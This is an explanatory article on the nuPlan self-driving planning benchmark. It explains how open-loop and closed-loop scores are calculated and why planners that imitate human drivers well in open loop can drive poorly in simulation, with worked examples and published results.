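# Do nuPlan planning scores measure safe driving? Open-loop scores, closed-loop scores and the PDM score

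## What does nuPlan test, and how do open-loop and closed-loop evaluation differ?

nuPlan is a public benchmark for planners. A planner is the part of a self-driving system that decides the path and speed of the car for the next few seconds. Other parts detect the surrounding vehicles and pedestrians and locate the car on a map; the planner takes their output and returns a trajectory, and a controller turns that trajectory into steering and acceleration. The self-driving company Motional proposed the benchmark in 2021 and ran a public competition on it in 2023. It remains in wide use: *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes it as the primary large-scale benchmark for closed-loop planning, in which the planner actually drives a simulated car.

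Earlier public datasets mostly tested prediction, which means forecasting where each road user will go next. In *nuPlan*, the original proposal, Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues (2021) argued that such tests suit planning badly. Merging now and merging a little later may both be right, but a measure based on distance from the recording gives a lower score to whichever choice is not in the recording. Caesar and colleagues wanted a benchmark in which a planner's decisions affected what happened next.

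### The recordings and what the planner receives

The finished nuPlan dataset holds 1,282 hours of human driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024, *Towards learning-based planning*). Each city has its own difficulties, such as double parking in Boston, crowded casino drop-off points in Las Vegas and left-hand traffic in Singapore. The dataset leaves out night driving and heavy rain because both would have degraded the automatic labelling, so no nuPlan score covers either.

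The labelling software ran after the drives, so it could use later frames as well as earlier ones to work out where an object had been. It inferred the state of each traffic light from the movement of the cars around it. The team used these labels to sort the recordings into 73 scenario types, based on thresholds for quantities like speed and distance. For example, the nuPlan (2023) documentation defines "near multiple vehicles" as driving faster than 6 m/s with more than six moving vehicles less than 8 metres away. The 2023 competition used 14 of these types.

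A simulation lasts up to 15 seconds and advances in steps of a tenth of a second. At each step the planner receives the route, the map and the last two seconds of traffic, and it has one second to compute a trajectory for the next eight seconds.

The simulator treats its maps and object tracks as the truth. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) point out in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that this rules out localisation errors, map errors and misdetections. nuPlan therefore cannot test whether a car would hit a pedestrian its cameras missed. Karnchanachari and colleagues tested one learned planner, Urban Driver, with noisier input, and its closed-loop score fell only from 0.67 to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they only shifted and resized objects the planner already knew about. They did not test missed objects, which are arguably the more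 dangerous error.

### One scenario, three simulations

Suppose the human driver in a recording moved from the right lane to the left, and a faster car behind then drove through the vacated space. The planner under test plans to stay in the right lane. Both choices are lawful and reasonably safe.

In open-loop evaluation, the ego vehicle (the car that the tested planner is supposed to control) follows the human driver's recorded path whatever the planner returns. The software compares each planned trajectory with what the human did over the following three, five and eight seconds. If the human moved into the left lane but the planner planned to stay in the right lane, the plan loses points because it ends about a lane's width from the recorded path. The simulation still moves the ego vehicle into the left lane, and the planner has to plan its next trajectory from there. A planned trajectory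 straight through a parked car causes no collision in the simulation and loses points only for its distance and heading errors against the human's path.

In closed-loop evaluation the ego vehicle goes where the planner sends it, so here it stays in the right lane. The software checks for collisions, departures from the road, progress along the route and other things covered in the next section, instead of comparing the vehicle's position with the human driver's. The result also depends on how the traffic behaves.

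With non-reactive traffic, all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The faster car behind therefore hits the ego vehicle from the rear, because the ego vehicle is now in a space that was empty in the recording. Caesar and colleagues expected cars "naively colliding with the ego vehicle" in this mode. Under the scoring rules, the ego vehicle is not at fault for that crash, but the replayed traffic becomes less realistic the more a planner's choices differ from the human driver's.

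With reactive traffic, the car behind slows down because a car-following formula controls its speed. Only vehicles react. Pedestrians and cyclists still replay the recording, because Karnchanachari and colleagues judged their behaviour too uncooperative to model. The simulated drivers also keep to the centre of their lane and ignore vehicles in the lanes beside them. Because of these limits, *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) and *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replace them with learned traffic models.

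Dauner and colleagues show a similar, real nuPlan scenario. A planner built from hand-written rules scored low in open loop because it chose a different lane from the human, but high in closed loop because it stayed on the road. A learned planner, PDM-Open, predicted the human's lane and did well in open loop, but when it had to drive, its small errors accumulated until the car left the road.

### How a planned trajectory becomes motion

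A planned trajectory is a list of timed positions and headings, and a planner can list positions that no car could reach. In closed-loop evaluation, nuPlan therefore uses a controller and a vehicle model to turn the plan into the simulated car's motion.

The controller is a linear quadratic regulator (LQR). It chooses steering and acceleration commands that minimise a weighted sum of squared tracking errors and squared control effort, so that the car stays near the plan without violent corrections. The commands go to a kinematic bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel and ignores tyre slip. In its textbook form the model is

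$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot{\theta} = \frac{v\tan\varphi}{L}$$

where $x$ and $y$ give the position of the rear axle, $\theta$ is the heading, $v$ the speed, $\varphi$ the steering angle and $L$ the distance between the axles. The simulator moves the car forward by one step, and the planner plans again from the new position.

This arrangement affects the scores in ways that have little to do with good planning. Dauner and colleagues report that the controller uses only the first two seconds of each trajectory, so the other six seconds count in open loop but don't affect how the car drives. They also submitted the human driver's recorded path as the plan. It scored 94 out of 100 in closed loop with replayed traffic, and they attribute part of the loss to the controller drifting off the path. With reactive traffic, the same path scored 80.

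### The Intelligent Driver Model

The formula behind the reactive cars is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), from 2000. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, developed it to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways, and they restricted it to a single lane without lane changes. It gives a car's acceleration as

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2, \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

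Here $v$ is the car's speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead, $\Delta v$ the speed at which the car is closing that gap, and $s^*$ the gap it would like to have. The remaining symbols are fixed settings. In their *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner and colleagues list the values they used when IDM controlled the ego vehicle:

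| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $v_0$ | desired speed | the speed limit, or 10 m/s if unknown |
| $s_0$ | minimum gap at standstill | 1 m |
| $T$ | desired time gap to the car ahead | 1.5 s |
| $a$ | maximum acceleration | 1 m/s² |
| $b$ | braking setting (comfortable deceleration in the original model) | 3 m/s² |
| $\delta$ | how sharply acceleration fades near the desired speed | 4 |

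The term with $v/v_0$ stops the car from accelerating past its desired speed, and the term with $s^*/s$ makes it brake when the gap is too small. For example, if a car with a desired speed of 15 m/s follows another car and both drive at 10 m/s, its desired gap is 16 metres, and its acceleration reaches zero at an actual gap of about 18 metres. If the vehicle ahead is standing still, the desired gap grows to about 45 metres. At 10 m/s, the car would then brake at 1.4 m/s² from 30 metres away and at 4.2 m/s², which exceeds $b$, from 20 metres. Treiber and colleagues intended this strong reaction in emergencies.

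IDM also serves as a baseline planner in nuPlan. The planner searches the map for a sequence of lanes to the goal, follows their centreline, and sets its speed with the IDM formula. It treats red lights as stationary obstacles. Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that this planner may have an unfair advantage in reactive traffic, where the other cars follow a similar formula. Their results only weakly support this concern. The IDM planner's score rose from 0.73 to 0.76 when the traffic became reactive, but a planner that drives straight at constant speed gained more, from 0.32 to 0.37.

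### Rules and imitation

IDM is a rule-based planner, which means engineers write down how the car should behave. Such planners can be much more elaborate. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) built sixteen planners from textbook parts, each pairing a method for finding a path with a method for choosing speeds and small deviations along it. The best scored 90.0 in non-reactive closed loop on Val14, a standard set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, mostly basic driving situations.

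The main alternative is imitation learning, which trains a planner to reproduce recorded human driving. A neural network receives the scene and proposes a trajectory, and training adjusts the network to reduce the distance between that trajectory and the one the human drove. This objective closely resembles the open-loop score, so imitation planners do well on it.

Planners that learn from recorded human driving suffer from covariate shift, a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the planner meets in use. The recordings contain only places where a competent human had driven. In closed loop, a small steering error puts the car slightly outside those places, where the next error tends to be larger. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives this as its first reason why the two kinds of evaluation disagree, since open-loop tests examine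 a planner in the states that the expert reached, while closed-loop tests examine it in the states that its own driving produces. A common remedy is to add artificially disturbed examples to the training data, though Karnchanachari and colleagues found that this did not close the gap for their baselines. Other developers use reinforcement learning, in which the planner learns from a reward in simulation, or add hand-written checks to a learned planner.

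### Which number is "the nuPlan score"?

A benchmark score is a proxy metric for safety, meaning that researchers measure it in place of safety itself. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimise for it. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern about driving benchmarks, because developers now use the scores to train planners and select trajectories as well as to compare finished systems.

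nuPlan has several such proxies, and whether "the nuPlan score" measures safe driving depends on which one a writer means. The open-loop score (OLS) measures resemblance to a human driver. The closed-loop score measures simulated driving, and it comes in a non-reactive version (CLS-NR) and a reactive version (CLS-R). The 2023 competition ranked its entrants by the average of all three, and the choice mattered, as the results that Dauner and colleagues reproduce for two baselines show:

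| Planner | OLS | CLS-NR | CLS-R | Competition average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver (imitation) | 86 | 70 | 68 | 75 |
| IDM (rules) | 29 | 75 | 72 | 59 |

IDM drove better in both kinds of traffic and still finished 16 points behind.

Papers still differ in which scores they report and what they call the nuPlan score. *CarPLAN* (2026) reports the OLS and both closed-loop scores separately. *DriveAnchor* (2026) uses "the nuPlan score" to mean the closed-loop score alone, while *ExecDiffuser* (2026) averages six closed-loop results from different scenario sets and traffic modes. Look's abstract gives "a nuPlan score of 79.3" for its planner in reactive traffic on Test14-hard, a set of scenarios chosen because an earlier rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, did badly on them. The same planner scores 90.4 on Val14, also with reactive traffic.

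## How are the nuPlan scores calculated?

The open-loop score and the two closed-loop scores have the same structure. For each scenario, the software gives the planner a value between 0 and 1 on several measures. Some of these values go into a weighted average. The others are penalty factors, which multiply that average, so one serious violation can reduce the whole scenario to zero. Dauner and colleagues write this as

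$$\text{scenario score} = \prod_{m \in M} s_m \;\times\; \frac{\sum_{w \in W} k_w\, s_w}{\sum_{w \in W} k_w}$$

where $M$ is the set of penalty factors, $W$ the set of averaged measures, $s$ the value on each measure and $k$ its weight. The planner's final score is the plain mean over all scenarios. Some papers report it on a scale from 0 to 1 and others multiply it by 100. Karnchanachari and colleagues print the equation without the division by the weights, which would allow closed-loop scores of up to 16, but the scores they report all lie between 0 and 1.

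### The open-loop score

To calculate the OLS, the software takes the current plan once per second of the scenario, reads off its position at one-second intervals, and measures the distance to where the human was at the same moment. If $d_k$ is that distance after $k$ seconds, the average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE) over a horizon of $H$ seconds are

$$\text{ADE}_H = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} d_k, \qquad \text{FDE}_H = d_H$$

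The average and final heading errors (AHE and FHE) use the same formulas, with the difference in heading in place of the distance. The software calculates all four errors for horizons of 3, 5 and 8 seconds, then averages each one over the three horizons and over the scenario.

Timing counts as much as position. A plan that follows the human's line exactly but runs one second late at 10 m/s is 10 metres off. Early errors also count more than late ones, because all three horizons include the first three seconds, but only the longest includes the last three. In the ADE, a metre of error at second 2 counts about five times as much as a metre at second 7.

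Each error $e$ then becomes a value between 0 and 1:

$$s = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{e}{e_{\max}}\right)$$

The bound $e_{\max}$ is 8 metres for the displacement errors and 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees, for the heading errors. An average displacement of 2 metres therefore gives 0.75, and anything from 8 metres upwards gives zero. The heading errors have twice the weight of the displacement errors:

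$$\text{OLS} = s_{\text{miss}} \times \frac{s_{\text{ADE}} + s_{\text{FDE}} + 2\,s_{\text{AHE}} + 2\,s_{\text{FHE}}}{6}$$

The OLS has only one penalty factor, $s_{\text{miss}}$, which is either 0 or 1. A plan is a "miss" if it strays more than 6 metres from the human's position within 3 seconds, 8 metres within 5 seconds or 16 metres within 8 seconds. If more than 30% of the plans in a scenario are misses, the scenario scores zero. The nuPlan documentation applies the 30% limit to each time horizon separately, whereas Karnchanachari and colleagues describe applying it to the average over the horizons.

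This rule has a large effect on the results. A planner that stays in its lane usually points in roughly the same direction as the human did, so it should collect most of the four points out of six that depend on heading. Yet the IDM planner, which follows lane centrelines, had an OLS of only 29 out of 100 in the competition. It probably drove faster or slower than the human, exceeded the distance limits and therefore scored zero in more than half of the scenarios. Dauner and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a scenario in which two learned planners fail to follow the lane over the full eight seconds and both receive an OLS of zero.

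### Pass-or-fail or graded?

The published descriptions differ on how to convert an error into a value. According to the nuPlan documentation and the text of Karnchanachari and colleagues' paper, an error below the bound gives 1 and an error above it gives 0. The graded formula above comes from Dauner and colleagues, who won the 2023 competition. An average displacement of 7 metres would give 1 under the pass-or-fail rule and 0.125 under the graded one.

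The competition results that Karnchanachari and colleagues publish are clear evidence for the graded rule. Averaged over all scenarios, the winning planner scored 0.962 on the miss rate and 0.597 on the final displacement error. If the second score came from a pass-or-fail rule, the planner's mean final error would have exceeded 8 metres in about 40% of scenarios. But a plan that is not a miss can end at most 6, 8 and 16 metres away at the three horizons, a mean of 10 metres. In those scenarios, the planner would have had to stay just inside the limits for misses or make a few enormous errors in each. Under the graded rule, 0.597 means a typical final error of a little over 3 metres.

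### The closed-loop score

The CLS has four penalty factors. Each is 1 unless the ego vehicle commits one of the violations in this table:

| Penalty factor | Violations that give 0 | Violations that give 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | one with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, or several with objects | one with an object, such as a traffic cone |
| Drivable area | a corner of the car is more than 0.3 m outside the drivable area | none |
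| Driving direction | more than 6 m against the traffic | between 2 and 6 m against the traffic |
| Making progress | less than 20% of the human driver's progress | none |

The factors multiply, so a planner that hits a cone and drives 3 metres against the traffic scores a quarter of its average. The drivable area includes lanes, intersections and car parks. The 0.3-metre allowance exists because the rectangle representing the ego vehicle is slightly larger than the real car.

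The check on driving direction depends on speed as well as distance. According to the nuPlan documentation, it measures how far the car moves against the traffic within any one second, so the 6-metre threshold corresponds to about 22 km/h. A car that drives in the oncoming lane at 20 km/h loses half of its score through this factor, while one that does so at 7 km/h loses nothing. A table in the documentation also gives this check a weight of 5, as if it belonged to the average. This looks like a mistake, because the accompanying text, Karnchanachari and colleagues, and Dauner and colleagues all treat it as a penalty factor.

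Four other measures make up the average:

| Measure | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision (TTC) | 5 | 1 if it stays above 0.95 s throughout, otherwise 0 |
| Ego progress (EP) | 5 | progress along the human's route as a share of the human's progress, at most 1 |
| Speed limit (SL) | 4 | 1 minus the mean excess speed divided by 2.23 m/s, at least 0 |
| Comfort (C) | 2 | 1 if seven limits on acceleration, jerk and turning hold throughout, otherwise 0 |

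With $P$ as the product of the four penalty factors, the whole score is

$$\text{CLS} = P \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 5\,\text{EP} + 4\,\text{SL} + 2\,\text{C}}{16}$$

**Time-to-collision** is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and heading. At every step, the software projects the ego vehicle and the surrounding road users forward in this way, in increments of a tenth of a second up to three seconds ahead, and checks whether they overlap. A car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 10 m/s fails once the gap falls below about 9.5 metres. One such moment lowers the average by 5/16, or 31 points out of 100, whether the shortest time was 0.9 seconds or 0.1. The check ignores road users behind the ego vehicle and includes those alongside only when the ego vehicle is in an intersection or not fully inside one lane.

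**Ego progress** brings the human driver back into the closed-loop score by comparing the distance the planner covers with the distance the human covered. Dauner and colleagues point out that the human drivers often exceeded the speed limit, which makes a perfect score practically impossible. Matching a speeding driver's distance can require the planner to speed too, but the weights favour obeying the limit. If the limit is 30 mph (13.4 m/s) and the human drove 10% faster, a planner that keeps to the limit loses about 3 points for progress, while one that matches the human's speed loses 15 points for speeding.

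Progress also affects the score through the penalty factor, which creates a sharp step. A planner with no other faults scores 75 out of 100 if it covers 21% of the human's distance, but zero if it covers 19%.

Motional took the **comfort** limits from recorded human driving. They include 4.05 m/s² for braking, 2.40 m/s² for speeding up and 4.89 m/s² for sideways acceleration, and limits on how quickly the acceleration and the heading may change. A planner loses 12.5 points if it breaks any limit even once, so it still scores far better by making an emergency stop than by colliding.

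Even good human driving does not satisfy all of these checks. Dauner and colleagues submitted the recorded human path as a plan in replayed traffic, and it averaged 94 out of 100 for TTC, 97 for the speed limit, 98 for the drivable area and 99 for at-fault collisions. Controller drift may explain part of the shortfall.

### Which collisions count as at fault?

A collision occurs when the rectangle around the ego vehicle overlaps the rectangle around another road user or object. The score counts only at-fault collisions, meaning those that a properly working planner should have prevented. Dauner and colleagues explain the restriction by the replayed traffic. The software decides from the circumstances at the moment of contact:

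| Situation | At fault? |
|---|---|
| The ego vehicle is standing still when something hits it | No |
| The ego vehicle hits a stopped car or another stationary object | Yes |
| Both are moving, and the front of the ego vehicle hits the other road user | Yes |
| Both are moving, and the other road user hits the ego vehicle from behind | No |
| Both are moving and touch at the side while the ego vehicle is fully inside one lane | No |
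| Both are moving and touch at the side while the ego vehicle is changing lanes | Yes |

A side collision counts as at fault if the ego vehicle was not keeping to its own lane. At intersections, Dauner and colleagues count any side collision as at fault, but the nuPlan documentation mentions only cases where the ego vehicle is not fully inside a single lane or a mapped path connecting lanes across the intersection.

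The penalty factor for collisions depends only on how many there are and what the car hits, not on how severe they are. The software estimates the impact from the speed lost, and developers can see the result in nuPlan's charts, but it doesn't affect the score. Scraping a parked car at walking pace and hitting a cyclist at 50 km/h both give zero. A collision that lasts for several time steps counts once, and the software then ignores the other road user in all later checks.

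This simple rule gives the wrong result in some cases. It doesn't count a rear-end collision against the planner even if the ego vehicle caused it by braking for no reason. It can also count a crash that no planner could have avoided, because the simulation contains only the road users that the recording car could detect at the time. A vehicle that was hidden from the recording car can suddenly appear right in front of the ego vehicle. Dauner and colleagues describe such collisions when discussing PDM-Hybrid, their planner that adds a learned correction to hand-written rules. PDM-Hybrid had at-fault collisions in about 2% of the Val14 scenarios.

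### An example in which the order reverses

An invented 15-second scenario takes place on a road with two lanes in the same direction. A pedestrian is standing beside a parked van at the edge of the right lane. The human driver stayed in that lane at a steady 10 m/s and passed close to the pedestrian.

Trajectory A follows the human's path but runs slightly closer to the kerb, and the front corner of the car clips the pedestrian. To be strict, we assume that A is a metre away from the human's position at every sample and that its heading is off by 0.04 radians.

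Trajectory B moves into the free left lane and slows down a little. Its distances from the human's position after one to eight seconds are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 metres. Its heading differs from the human's by 0.1 radians during the first three seconds, while it changes lanes, and matches it afterwards. We also assume that every plan in the open-loop test has these errors.

B's average displacement is 2 metres over the 3-second horizon, 3.2 metres over 5 seconds and 5.75 metres over 8 seconds. The mean of these is 3.65 metres, so its value is $1 - 3.65/8 = 0.544$. Its final displacements are 3, 6 and 12 metres, with a mean of 7 metres and a value of 0.125. None of the distances exceeds the limits of 6, 8 and 16 metres, so B is not a miss even though it ends 12 metres away. The heading errors follow in the same way:

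| Open-loop measure | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | factor | 1 | 1 |
| Average displacement | 1 | 0.875 | 0.544 |
| Final displacement | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Average heading | 2 | 0.950 | 0.918 |
| Final heading | 2 | 0.950 | 0.958 |
| **OLS** | | **0.925** | **0.737** |

In closed loop, A hits a stationary pedestrian. This counts as an at-fault collision, so A's penalty factor is 0. B commits no violation. It returns to its earlier speed after passing the pedestrian and covers 135 metres, compared with the human's 150.

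| Closed-loop measure | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | factor | 0 | 1 |
| Other penalty factors | factor | 1 | 1 |
| Time-to-collision | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Ego progress | 5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Speed limit | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Comfort | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **CLS** | | **0** | **0.969** |

Out of 100 points, A scores 19 more than B in open loop and 97 fewer in closed loop. The pedestrian doesn't affect A's open-loop score because the OLS doesn't check for collisions. The open-loop gap depends on the graded rule. Under the pass-or-fail wording, all of B's errors would be within the bounds, and both trajectories would have an OLS of 1.

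Stopping for the pedestrian can score even worse in open loop. A car that brakes from 10 m/s at 3 m/s² is 13.5 metres behind the human after three seconds, and the limit is 6 metres. If more than 30% of the plans in the scenario exceeded the limit, the OLS would be zero. In closed loop, a planner that stopped, waited a few seconds and then drove on might cover 80 metres and score about 0.85. If it never moved again, it would cover 17 metres, or 11% of the human's distance, and its CLS would also be zero.

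### Where the weights come from

Karnchanachari and colleagues chose the OLS weights to maximise planners' overall performance against recorded human driving. They describe the closed-loop scoring as "an initial proposal" that reflects the natural importance of each measure, and they tuned it by hand for their dataset and simulator. The 5:5:4:2 ratio gives a TTC violation 2.5 times the weight of a comfort violation. That weighting is based on their judgement of what matters in driving, not on crash statistics or measured harm.

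They also found that the closed-loop measures reward conservative driving. A planner that stays on the road and avoids collisions may score better than one that tries to drive like a human. They concluded that nuPlan needs more detailed measures, adapted to the type of scenario, to distinguish simple rule-following from desirable driving.

The competition results give some idea of how much the weights matter. In non-reactive traffic, the winner and the runner-up, a team called AutoHorizon, had these average values:

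| Measure | Winner | AutoHorizon |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision | 0.925 | 0.905 |
| Ego progress | 0.914 | 0.915 |
| Speed limit | 0.997 | 0.960 |
| Comfort | 0.919 | 0.990 |
| At-fault collision | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| **CLS-NR** | **0.928** | **0.890** |

The first four rows average 0.939 for the winner and 0.933 for AutoHorizon under the official weights. With equal weights, AutoHorizon would lead slightly, 0.943 to 0.939, because comfort would count for more. The winner would probably still have finished ahead overall, because it did better on all four penalty factors, which account for most of the gap between the two planners.

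## Does predicting the human driver well mean driving safely?

In the first broad comparison of planners on nuPlan, the planners that best predicted the human driver were among the worst at driving. Many newer planners do well at both, but a planner's open-loop score can still rise while its driving stays the same or gets worse. Researchers have found several reasons for this.

### The comparison on Val14

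Dauner and colleagues made the comparison in 2023. They built Val14 as a stand-in for the competition's hidden test scenarios. It covers the competition's 14 scenario types, with up to 100 scenarios of each. The total is 1,118 because nuPlan's validation recordings contain fewer than 100 scenarios of some types. The scenarios start at least 15 seconds apart so that none overlap.

The team trained four learned planners on the same set of about 177,000 scenarios and ran them alongside two rule-based ones:

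| Planner | Method | OLS | CLS-NR | CLS-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | learned, from the route's centreline and the car's own motion | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | learned, from a graph of the lanes | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | learned, from map outlines and road users | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | learned, from a bird's-eye image | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | rules, choosing among 15 simulated trajectories | 42 | 93 | 92 |
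| IDM | rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |

The three planners with an OLS above 80 have the three lowest closed-loop scores in both kinds of traffic. The rank correlation between the OLS and the CLS-NR in this table is −0.89, on a scale where 1 means that two scores put the planners in the same order and −1 means that the orders are exactly opposite.

PDM-Open had the highest OLS of all, yet it receives no information about other cars, pedestrians or traffic lights. It is a small neural network whose inputs are 120 metres of the route's centreline and the last two seconds of the ego vehicle's motion. A planner can therefore rank first on the open-loop score without being able to respond to a pedestrian in the road.

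Open-loop and closed-loop scores also conflicted within a single planner. When Dauner and colleagues lowered IDM's maximum acceleration from 1 m/s² to 0.1 m/s², its OLS rose from 38 to 48, but its CLS-NR fell from 76 to 66 and its CLS-R from 77 to 54. A car that barely accelerates tends to drive poorly, but in these scenarios its planned positions were closer to the human driver's.

Motional's own baselines give a less tidy picture. Karnchanachari and colleagues report these scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

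| Planner | OLS | CLS-NR | CLS-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Raster planner (learned, from an image) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| IDM | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Straight line at constant speed | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

IDM again drives best despite a poor OLS. But the straight-line planner comes last on every score, and Urban Driver beats the raster planner on every score, so in four of the six pairs of planners, the one with the higher OLS also drives better. Urban Driver did much better here than in Dauner and colleagues' test, probably because the two teams trained it on different data and with different settings.

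Karnchanachari and colleagues also trained Urban Driver on Las Vegas alone and tested it in all four cities. They concluded that open-loop and closed-loop performance correlate only weakly, because in Las Vegas the OLS was 0.91 and the closed-loop score was 0.57, while the two scores were much closer elsewhere. Their results support a more limited conclusion, because the OLS and both closed-loop scores rank the cities in the same order (Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore). The OLS did show where the planner would struggle, but not how well it would drive in Las Vegas.

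### The 2023 competition

Twenty-five teams entered the competition. The top three were:

| Place | Approach | OLS | CLS (two traffic modes) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dauner and colleagues | rules with a learned correction | 83 | 93 and 93 | 90 |
| 2. AutoHorizon | learned plan, then an optimiser | 85 | 88 and 89 | 87 |
| 3. Pegasus | learned plan, then collision checks | 88 | 82 and 85 | 85 |

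Their open-loop ranking is the reverse of their closed-loop ranking. The fourth team, AID, averaged 83 with a learned planner and a method from game theory. None of the four relied on imitation alone. Karnchanachari and colleagues concluded that learned planners needed their output processed further before they could drive in closed loop.

### Small errors compound

One cause of the conflict is that open-loop evaluation puts the car back on the human's path before every new plan. Suppose a planner always heads 0.02 radians (about one degree) to the left on a straight road and never steers back. At 10 m/s, the car drifts 0.2 metres sideways every second. In open loop, each plan starts on the human's path and ends 1.6 metres from it eight seconds later. With no other errors, the planner gets an OLS of about 95 out of 100.

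In closed loop, each plan starts from the position the car reached under the previous plan. A 2-metre-wide car in a 3.5-metre lane reaches the lane marking after about four seconds. By the end of a 15-second scenario, it is 3 metres from where the human drove, perhaps in oncoming traffic or among parked cars.

Real planners do not usually repeat the same error, and a good one steers back. But planners trained by imitation learn this poorly because the recordings contain few examples of a car that has drifted halfway out of its lane, a problem known as covariate shift.

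Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, tested a remedy while developing a planner called PlanTF. During training they shifted the ego vehicle away from its recorded position at random, but kept the human's path as the target, so that the network had to learn to return to it. They also recalculated all coordinates relative to the shifted car, because the network always receives the scene from the car's own viewpoint when it drives. On Test14-random, a set of 280 nuPlan scenarios, one version of the planner improved as follows:

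| Training | OLS | CLS-NR |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded positions only | 78.9 | 71.9 |
| Shifted positions | 80.9 | 74.3 |
| Shifted positions and recalculated coordinates | 81.1 | 86.0 |

The planner's score rose 14 points in closed loop but only 2 in open loop. A developer who looked only at the open-loop score would hardly have noticed the improvement.

### The ego-history shortcut

The same treatment did not help a version of PlanTF that received the car's past motion. Its CLS-NR was about 65 with or without the treatment. This version's main problem was that it had learned a shortcut.

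In the recordings, a car that has just begun to brake usually keeps braking for another second or two. A network that receives the car's past speeds can predict this without using any information about what made the driver brake, such as a pedestrian. This shortcut works well in open loop, because the recorded human always starts the braking. In closed loop the network has to start the braking itself, which it hasn't learned to do. The car's past speeds show no braking, so the network carries on as before.

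Cheng and colleagues measured the effect by changing what the network received about the ego vehicle:

| Information about the ego vehicle | OLS | CLS-NR | CLS-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two seconds of past motion | 90.3 | 61.0 | 59.9 |
| Current position and heading only | 81.1 | 86.0 | 79.4 |
| … plus speed | 86.4 | 81.3 | 75.8 |
| … plus acceleration | 87.7 | 81.8 | 74.5 |
| … plus steering angle | 88.5 | 83.3 | 77.5 |

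Removing the past motion and all information about current movement lowered the open-loop score by 9 points and raised the non-reactive closed-loop score by 25. Even the current steering angle could lead the network to plan a bad trajectory. When Cheng and colleagues changed only that angle during a left turn, from 0.15 to 0.5 radians, the planned trajectory went off the road.

A planner does need its speed as an input. To keep this information without the shortcut, they randomly hid the speed, acceleration and steering inputs during training, which forced the network to use the rest of the scene as well. With all the inputs available at test time, the planner scored 87.1 on OLS, 86.5 on CLS-NR and 80.6 on CLS-R, so the conflict between the scores nearly disappeared.

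Dauner and colleagues saw the same pattern in PDM-Open. When the planner was not given the centreline, adding past motion as an input raised its OLS from 69 to 72 and lowered its CLS-NR from 50 to 34. They also suspect that PlanCNN drove best among their learned planners because it receives no information about the ego vehicle's motion.

The shortcut seems to come from imitation learning, not from the information about the car's own motion. *CarPlanner* (2025, unrelated to *CarPLAN*) reports that hiding the ego vehicle's history improves a planner trained by imitation but harms one trained by reinforcement learning. In *DriveMLP* (2026), information about the car's own motion helps a simple network trained in closed-loop simulation, although it hurts imitation planners. This is probably because a planner that merely continues its last movement soon crashes in simulation, so training discourages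 the habit. With reactive traffic, this network of about 2.3 million parameters outperforms several more complex imitation planners.

### PDM-Hybrid: a higher score for the same driving

The third cause is the benchmark's design. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan, while the OLS covers all eight. About 78% of the weight in the OLS average falls on errors from the third second onwards, and the penalty for misses depends on the limits at 3, 5 and 8 seconds. Most of the OLS therefore depends on a part of the plan that the car never drives, because a new plan replaces each plan after a tenth of a second.

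Dauner and colleagues used this gap to build PDM-Hybrid. It starts with the trajectory from PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that drove best in their comparison. A small neural network, similar to PDM-Open, then predicts how far each later point on this trajectory is from where a human would be, and the planner shifts those points accordingly:

$$w_{\text{Hybrid}}(t) = \begin{cases} w_{\text{Closed}}(t) & \text{if } t \le C \\ w_{\text{Closed}}(t) + \varphi(t) & \text{if } t > C \end{cases}$$

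Here $w(t)$ is the planned position and heading at time $t$, $\varphi(t)$ is the learned correction, and $C$ is the time after which it applies. They tried several values of $C$ on Val14:

| Correction applies | OLS | CLS-R |
|---|---|---|
| never (PDM-Closed) | 42 | 92 |
| after 3 s | 72 | 92 |
| after 2.5 s | 84 | 92 |
| after 2 s | 84 | 92 |
| from the start | 87 | 58 |

Correcting the planned trajectory only after its first two seconds doubled the OLS from 42 to 84. The car drove exactly as before, because the controller received the same first two seconds with or without the correction. When the correction applied from the start, the OLS rose by only 3 more points. The learned component was now steering the car, and the CLS-R fell to 58, close to the 54 of PDM-Open.

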